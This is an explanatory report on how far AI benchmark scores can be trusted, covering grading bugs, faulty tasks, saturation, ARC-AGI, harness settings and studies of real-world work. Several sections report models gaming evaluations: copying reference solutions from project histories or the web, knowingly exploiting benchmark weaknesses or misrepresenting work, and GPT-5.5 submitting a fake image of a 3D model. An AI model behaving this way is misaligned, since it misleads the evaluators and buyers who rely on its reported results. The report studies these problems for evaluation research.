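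A programming mistake can do more damage. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) found that the scoring code of a widely used agent benchmark put the correct solution into a database to work out the expected result, and never removed it. Any later check could find that solution whatever the agent had done, so scores rose without any agent exploiting the mistake. When Chen replayed 4,320 attempts with corrected scoring, the success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 percent.

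Wang, Li and colleagues (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026) built an automated auditor to find out how common such weaknesses are, and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and obtained nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. In many cases, the designers hadn't properly separated the agent from the grader or had left answers where the agent could access them.

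The audit measured what the graders would allow, not what models do in ordinary tests. Published scores on those nine benchmarks may therefore still have value, but readers can't rule out cheating from the scores alone. Repairs worked well on benchmarks with a sound basic design, cutting the share of exploitable tasks on four of them from nearly all to under 10 percent. On other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a round of repairs blocked the original exploits, but the auditor soon found new ones.

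### Faults that lower scores

Many benchmark faults lower scores instead of raising them. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, broken test environments and bad grading. The agent reported major defects in 25.7 percent of all tasks and 20.6 percent of tasks for agents. Experts who reviewed 56 of the major findings fully agreed with 73 percent of them, so the true share of defective tasks is probably somewhat lower.

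Removing the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average scores by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores rose because correct work had been failing many of the faulty tasks. Removing hard tasks that an auditor mistook for broken ones would also raise scores, but the researchers report test results that are evidence against this explanation.

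SWE-Bench Pro has some faults that let incomplete work pass and others that can fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark's public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. The agents judged that the main fault in 4.1 percent of the tasks was a test that let incomplete work pass, and the engineers judged the same of 9.4 percent. Most of the other faults would tend to fail good work.

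Subtracting the lenient tasks leaves roughly 23 to 25 percent of the benchmark where a correct solution might fail. If correct solutions always failed on those tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 75 to 77 percent. The best published score was 80.3 percent. We would expect a score like this if some models had found the original programmers' solutions, but it doesn't prove anything improper, because a model can also happen to write its solution the way an overly strict test expects.

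### Models that copied the solution

A model can raise its score by copying a solution instead of working one out. SWE-Bench Pro gave the model a copy of the project that included its later history, with the original solution. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, had caught Claude models using that solution. Copying, unlike remembering, doesn't require the solution to have been in the training data.

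Gupta and colleagues found that access to the later history inflated the scores of the affected models by up to 6.9 percent. Four of the five published scores that they couldn't match in their main comparison were on this benchmark.

Reward hacking means earning a score without doing the intended task. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study of it at Cursor. An AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, had retrieved the known solution in 63 percent of its successes, more often from the public web than from the project's history. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

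If 63 percent of the successes were copied, the copied solutions accounted for about 55 points of the original score, yet the model's score fell by only 14. The model could apparently have passed about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, though it may have memorised some of the answers. A copied or memorised solution raises the score only when the model would otherwise have failed the task.

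The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in the same test. Jain also saw more copying when Cursor told models to keep working without stopping. Cursor sells models that compete with Claude, but its own Composer 2.5 lost the most, 20.7 points, so the results don't simply favour the company.

A model's success at finding a published solution is weak evidence of how it would handle a company's new bug, which has no published solution. This is true even though programmers look things up all the time.

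*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) shows a developer choosing to report the less flattering score. Poolside, which makes the Laguna models, found that all four agent benchmarks it used allowed some form of copying. It removed the solutions from the project histories before testing its own models, and disclosed that it had done so. Grossman and Milgrom's argument suggests that other developers with nothing to hide would do the same, until any score from an unrepaired version looked suspicious. That would happen only if buyers knew the loophole existed.

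### When the ranking survives

Suppose model A can do 70 percent of a benchmark's tasks and model B can do 60 percent. The table shows their scores when one or both use a loophole to pass some of the tasks they can't do.

| Use of the loophole | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model uses it | 70% | 60% |
| Both use it on 20% of the tasks they can't do | 76% | 68% |
| Only B uses it, on 20% of those tasks | 70% | 68% |
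| Only B uses it, on 40% of those tasks | 70% | 76% |

When A and B use the loophole equally, their scores are too high and the gap between them shrinks, but A still comes first. When only B uses it, B can overtake A. Private testing has a similar effect. If every developer published the best of ten versions, buyers could allow for it, but they can't fairly compare one developer's best of 27 with another's only attempt.

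A fault that affects every model can still change the ranking if it helps some more than others. In Chen's audit, the correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points, and a different agent ranked first.

Jain's figures for a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, show how uneven copying can be. They cover 18 combinations of model and effort setting. The "blocked" columns give results when the models had no access to the web or the project's later history.

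| Model and setting | Score, open | Score, blocked | Rank, open | Rank, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

The best model kept its place, but Composer fell from the middle of the list to the bottom. A buyer who used the original ranking to choose between Composer and Opus 4.6 would have picked the wrong one for work with no solution to copy.

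Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because of copying, and replaced it with Datacurve's DeepSWE. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. DeepSWE also has different tasks, so copying can't account for the whole change. Artificial Analysis now checks successful attempts on two of the index's three benchmarks and gives zero to any it judges to be reward hacking.

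Copying also distorts comparisons over time. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts on five benchmarks for Scale AI, the company that created SWE-Bench Pro. It counted a violation only when the record showed that the model had knowingly exploited a weakness or misrepresented its work. On selected SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the models had passed, the share with a violation rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, and from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share then fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

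The models didn't all have the same access to the web and to project histories, so these figures may partly reflect those differences. The loophole is also hard to close. In the repairs Luo and colleagues studied, blocking one route to a solution could leave another open, so they had to run new attempts and check those too. A revised benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), appeared in October.

On the original version, a model could lose points by copying less. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the selected tasks than Fable 5, and 12 of Fable 5's 13 extra passes had involved a violation.

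## What do saturation and the move to harder benchmarks reveal?

Developers tend to move to a harder benchmark once the best models all score about equally well on the old one. If high scores on the old benchmark reflected only skill at that particular test, most of the models' gains should disappear on the new one. The leading models would no longer rank highest, and every model would start again with low scores.

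### When a benchmark stops separating models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. It calls a tie at lower scores stagnation, because the benchmark may still distinguish between better models.

They built an index from the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. The first step is to estimate how large a gap chance could produce:

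SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m)

Here m is the square root of the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. The index is then

S = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)² / SE²)

It is close to 0 when the top models are clearly separated and 1 when they tie.

On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. The formula treats the 500 questions as about 22, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92. With all 500 counted, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14. That would move the benchmark from the most saturated of the study's five categories to the second least, even though an ordinary significance test still couldn't separate the first model from the fifth. When Akhtar and colleagues used full question counts for all 60 of their benchmarks, the order of the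 benchmarks barely changed, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category.

Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than their headline count of 29 out of 60 benchmarks with an index of at least 0.7. That count also includes some benchmarks where scores stagnated below the maximum, such as LiveBench, which has an index of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79 percent.

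### Age, curation and hidden questions

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55 percent were saturated, compared with 43 percent of those released in the previous two years. That difference alone was not statistically significant, but age and size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered many properties together. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the same gap looks more reliable under the formula when there are more questions.

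Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed benchmark. But the age trend would look much the same if models had simply become more capable, since more generations of models have been tested on older benchmarks.

Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the comparison is less secure because the crowdsourced ones were older on average. This advantage may also be temporary. The study describes ARC-AGI, one of the expert-written benchmarks, as still unsaturated, but by June 2026 a model had scored 98.5 percent on its first version.

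Hiding the questions made no detectable difference to saturation. If leaked answers were the main cause, benchmarks with private questions should have stayed useful for longer, because developers can't train on questions they don't have. This is only weak evidence against leakage as the main cause, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if all four had been unsaturated, the result would not have been convincing, because four benchmarks chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 7 percent of the time if about half of all benchmarks are saturated.

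The result also doesn't rule out other kinds of preparation, since a developer can practise on similar questions without seeing the hidden ones. The index measures how closely the top scores bunch together, not how far they exceed the models' real ability. So leaks could have inflated scores on the public benchmarks while something else caused the bunching on both public and hidden ones.

### Why points near the ceiling mean little

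A one-point difference near the top of a benchmark can represent a large difference in skill or none at all. In the simple model of question difficulty that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNet, going from 98 to 99 percent takes as much extra skill as going from 50 to 61 percent. But on a 500-question test, one point is only five questions, and an AI model can easily gain or lose that many by luck.

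ARC Prize's *Results* shows that models tied near the maximum score on one benchmark can differ on a harder one. Ten of the models tested between June and November 2026 scored exactly 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same ten ranged from 89.2 to 95.8 percent.

Faulty tasks also make up a larger share of a model's failures as its score rises. Suppose that 10 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject correct solutions. A model that scores 50 percent fails 50 tasks, a fifth of them faulty, but when a model scores 85 percent, two thirds of its 15 failures are on faulty tasks. To score above 90 percent, it has to guess what the faulty tests accept.

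Something like this seems to have happened on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's hard tasks, which found 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, defective. That rate can't be extended to all 500 tasks, because models tend to fail faulty tasks, so the hard tasks include a disproportionate share of them. But 82 tasks are 16 percent of the benchmark, far more than the few percentage points that separated leading models.

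OpenAI released Verified in August 2024. In February 2026 it retired the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which turned out to have similar problems. An automatic filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's supervised agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and its engineers judged 249 of them broken. The company withdrew its recommendation.

By then the top score on Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Faulty tasks can't easily explain the rise, since they were there from the start. Copied solutions could explain some of it, because newer models copied more. But the largest loss Cursor measured when it blocked copying was 21 points, and subtracting that still leaves 36 points of the rise. Models had probably become much better at this kind of work, either because they were more capable in general or because developers had trained them heavily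 on similar tasks.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series is better for studying stage-specific skill because its designers have twice replaced the benchmark with a harder one. The researcher François Chollet devised the series to test whether AI systems can solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. The first two versions use coloured-grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent, and that each task in the second version was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

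OpenAI's o3-preview passed 75 percent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. By December 2025, the best commercial model had reached 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers had reached 54 percent (ARC Prize, 2025). In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* called both versions effectively saturated, largely because developers had built extra software around the models.

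ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, changed the format by putting a model into a simple game without explaining the rules or the goal. The model has to find out what its actions do, work out how to win, and finish in few moves. A score of 100 percent means completing every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

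The best model at ARC-AGI-3's launch scored 0.51 percent. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. Scores had fallen back to near zero, as the stage-specific hypothesis predicts.

However, low scores when a benchmark launches are weak evidence for that hypothesis. Designers want a new benchmark to be hard for current models, so its first scores would be low even if the skills behind the old benchmarks were completely general.

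### The same model with a better memory

The way ARC Prize ran the models also caused part of the fall. Its standard setup gives every model the same plain interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that this setup discarded a model's private reasoning after each move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every turn.

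OpenAI ran the same model with two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings of this kind if they are available to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out software made to solve the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports results from both its standard setup and a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own memory features. The table gives scores on unpublished games.

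| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2 percent.

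The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent reflects both a better model and a better setup. On the standard setup alone, the gain was still 55 points in two months. The best score on that setup rose from 0.51 to 81.2 percent in less than eight months.

The adapter raises GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 70.3 to 100 percent by letting the model use what it has already worked out, not by making it more capable. The higher score is more relevant to a buyer whose software keeps the model's reasoning, and the lower one to a buyer whose software discards it. The standard setup can also produce odd results. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 percent on that setup with its reasoning switched off but 17.5 percent with a low level of reasoning. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every level.

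### Do the leaders keep their places?

Models that rank high on one version of ARC-AGI tend to rank high on the next. We would not expect this if success on one version came only from that version's quirks. ARC Prize lists scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 for 37 models or model families tested between June and November 2026, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.94. For the 19 that also have ARC-AGI-3 scores, the correlation between the second version and the third is 0.89.

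These correlations are high partly because the models differ so much. Their scores on ARC-AGI-1 range from 22.7 to 98.5 percent, and almost any two tests would rank the same models at the top and bottom. The list also mixes the two setups for ARC-AGI-3. All of these models came out after ARC-AGI-2, most more than a year later, so their developers could have prepared for both of the first two versions.

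The order is less stable among close rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 92.5 to 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but lost to it by 7.8 to 30.2 percent in ARC Prize's July results for ARC-AGI-3. In November, the order at the top depended on the setup. Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100 to 97.7 on ARC Prize's main list.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a new version of the coding benchmark FrontierCode, with tasks from more projects and stricter grading. The reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1.

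| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The top two kept their places and most of their scores. SWE-2 dropped from third to last, while the other three stayed in the same order. All six had started within 8 points, so a uniform increase in difficulty should have lowered their scores by roughly the same amount. Instead, Opus 5.5's lead over Grok grew from 7 points to 17.

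SWE-2 may have had more skill specific to the old version, or it may be weaker on larger jobs. Either way, a buyer who chose it over Grok because of the old scores would have had the worse model for the work in version 2.0. The results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are hard to explain by skill at the test alone, although both versions of the benchmark come from the same company and use the same grading method.

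### General progress or quick retargeting

Fast gains on each new benchmark could mean that models are becoming more capable in general, or that developers have become quick at preparing models for whatever test comes next.

There is good evidence that retargeting works. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic. In the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest, the winning score on private tasks rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the contest's public leaderboard, close to the best commercial model's score a year earlier. Nobody would expect a model that small to draft a contract or repair a large program. A system can therefore earn a respectable score on ARC-AGI-2 without much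 general capability.

Special software can do the same for ARC-AGI-3. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Without further training, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 percent on the public games, against 13 percent with the standard setup. The researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the total. They also designed the software for this benchmark, so it falls on the wrong side of Chollet's line. But the models must already have been able to write and test such programs. They needed to be prompted to work that way and given a means of keeping track.

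This suggests that ARC-AGI-3 scores were low in the spring partly because the models weren't using abilities they had. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8 percent on games that untrained people can win. Some of the later rise may therefore have come from models using their existing abilities better, rather than from new general capability or practice at the games.

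OpenAI's case for general progress is that one model reached the top of very different benchmarks at once. *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on the security benchmark ExploitBench, along with the ARC-AGI-3 result. A rich developer could have prepared for all three separately, so the combination isn't conclusive. New mathematics is more persuasive, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, which can't have been memorized because no earlier proof existed.

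Retargeting alone is therefore a poor explanation of what the leading models can do. It could still explain much of the speed of progress on ARC-AGI-3, since developers had 25 public games to study from March onwards. To tell how much it contributed, researchers would need to know how much of each model's training involved such games, which the developers haven't published.

General progress in mathematics and games doesn't guarantee progress everywhere. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra's score as proof of human-level general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, but said the key question is how robust that ability is. He expects the model to be strongest where software can check the answer and to have more trouble with open-ended work.

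ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Models released before then will have had no chance to practise on it. If they rank in the same order on ARC-AGI-4 as on ARC-AGI-3 under the same setup, retargeting can't explain the match. But the comparison will work only if the tasks are easy enough for some of those models to pass. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every score was below 1 percent, which separated the models no better than a ten-way tie at 98.5 would.

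## Do benchmark scores predict useful work?

Models that do well on one version of a benchmark usually do well on the next, but this shows only that scores on one test predict scores on another. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance on the outcome people care about, such as code that a software project accepts or a design that a client pays for. Psychologists measure it for hiring tests by comparing applicants' scores with the ratings their supervisors later give them. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance at 0.31. Even a correlation that weak can help an employer choose among applicants it doesn't know.

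Inflated benchmark scores can still rank models correctly, and a correlation only concerns the ranking. Most studies of AI at work provide more evidence on whether scores overstate the level of models' useful work than on whether they rank the models correctly.

### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

A bar exam doesn't check whether a lawyer can remember what a client said yesterday, notice that a page is missing from a contract, or ask for help when the instructions make no sense. Examiners can leave these out because nearly everyone who passes can do them. In people, exam skill and job skill tend to occur together, because candidates already have these ordinary abilities and the intelligence and diligence that get them through the exam also help at work.

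Models develop some abilities more than others. The best models still gave inconsistent answers to the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* in the same autumn that AI systems were proving new theorems.

Suppose that job performance is the average of two abilities, one that the exam tests and one that it doesn't, and that both vary equally. If the correlation between the abilities is c, the correlation between the exam score and job performance is

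√((1 + c)/2)

The exam's correlation with job performance is 0.89 if c is 0.6, as it might be among people, and 0.71 if c is zero.

The error in predicting the level of performance can be worse. An employer may know from experience that people who score 90 do the job well, but they do so partly because of abilities the test doesn't measure, and a model with the same score may lack those abilities. In many jobs, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, just as accurate arithmetic doesn't help if an invoice is paid to the wrong supplier. The common factor in models' benchmark scores is little evidence that a model has the untested abilities, because most benchmarks leave out the same ones.

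### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) compared automatic test results with the judgments of maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a software project accepts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 changes that five models wrote for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told which changes came from models. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68 percent of them, so METR treated a 68 percent acceptance rate as a perfect score.

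On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56 percent of the tasks. The maintainers would have accepted their work on about 21 percent, or a little over 30 percent after the adjustment. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Leaked answers can't explain this gap, because the maintainers reviewed the same code that was tested.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, or broke something else. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 tasks respectively, so a buyer who compared only the test scores would not have seen that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

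Five models are too few for a useful correlation between test scores and acceptance, which would have to be about 0.88 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. It is also unclear whether the gap between the two is growing. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR included only models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

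METR doesn't think the results show a fixed limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a programmer would normally revise a rejected change, and clearer instructions might have prevented many of the style faults. In METR's earlier comparison, which used 18 much larger tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of them, but none of its work was ready to merge.

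### Benchmark hours and office hours

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

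The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR estimates each task's length from the times of the people who completed it, and sometimes only a few people tried. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in these estimates changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

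A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

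METR also gave models work that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

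OpenAI has assessed how well its models do the work its own researchers need done. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, it followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Citing that paper, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

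The September and November figures are compatible, because a model that sometimes finishes a three-day task with guidance may often fail a three-hour task alone. But a 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. These figures may come from different models, so the true ratio could be smaller or larger.

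The gap looks much bigger at the stricter standard of 80 percent success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates from benchmark scores that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks at that rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, an implied 12 minutes or so. After Naam matched the models, the benchmark estimates were still 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

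These ratios depend on an extrapolation from a general index of benchmark scores, not on METR's own measurements of the same models. They are also sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15 percent of the tasks employees assign are impossible as written. A model would then have to complete 94 percent of the others to succeed 80 percent of the time overall. If more than a fifth were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent at any task length. A 50 percent standard is much easier to meet, requiring success on only 59 percent of the possible tasks in the first case.

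Impossible tasks may therefore explain much of the gap between 12 minutes and 26.7 hours. They don't explain all of it, because ordinary jobs include vague or unworkable requests, and a good colleague given one would come back after ten minutes and say what was missing.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Useful work also depends on what happens after the model finishes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent.

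These gains shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing software. MIT Sloan's account of the study reports increases of 50 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases. LeadDev reports increases of 741 percent in lines of code, 65 percent in proposed changes and 20 percent in releases. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

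Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version shows how strong the effect is. Let A be the work that AI speeds up and H the work that people still do, with both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. Output is then

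(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

| AI-assisted work (A) | Human work (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.59 |

Raising A by 180 percent raises output by only 24 percent, which is close to the measured rise in releases. Even a model that wrote unlimited code would add only two more percentage points. But if A rose by 180 percent and people also did 30 percent more of their own part of the work, output would rise by 59 percent.

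A small rise in releases therefore doesn't show that benchmarks overstate how well models write code. If finished code waits three weeks for a manager's approval, the delay comes from the firm's process, and a better model won't help much. If it waits because a reviewer has to repair it, as METR's maintainers might have had to, the model's code is at least part of the problem. Release counts can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would need to measure how long people spend checking and correcting AI code compared with code from colleagues. The flat usage figures may have a third cause, since an app can work perfectly and still attract no users.

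Using AI can slow people down. METR reported in 2025 that experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI. At the time, the leading models were solving roughly half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The tools and the programmers' habits have changed since then.

Researchers can remove the firm's bottlenecks by giving everyone the same task and changing only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants, randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had only one task, and a computer could time the result. But the same design with ten models and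 thirty tasks would show directly whether models with higher benchmark scores make people more productive.

### Work that a client would pay for

The Remote Labor Index, from CAIS and Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

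When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that by July 2026 the scores were 16.1 percent for Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. New US export controls interrupted its test after 218 of 240 projects, but its score would still have been 14.6 percent if it had failed the other 22. Some of the improvement came from a better agent setup, in which a second agent played a demanding client and sent poor work back.

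In these projects, the time a person needed poorly predicted how hard the work was for AI, so a time horizon measured on software tasks can't be applied to them.

Models score much higher on GDPval, which tests the same kind of work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built it from tasks in 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. GPT-5's work was at least as good in 38.8 percent of comparisons, but it scored 1.7 percent on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, but four months later the newer GPT-5.5 completed only about one in sixteen freelance projects.

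GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use real work, so realism alone doesn't guarantee that a score means what it seems to. GDPval's tasks come with the background the model needs, and most end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve 3D models, video or audio, which an agent has to inspect with specialist software. GDPval is probably the more relevant benchmark for a buyer who wants reports, and the Remote Labor Index for one who wants animations.

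Scores also depend on who marks the work. When CAIS tried replacing its human reviewers with AI judges, the judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of its 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the file and examining the shapes. A firm could have used the AI judges' scores to choose among the models, but it would have greatly overestimated how many projects it could hand over.

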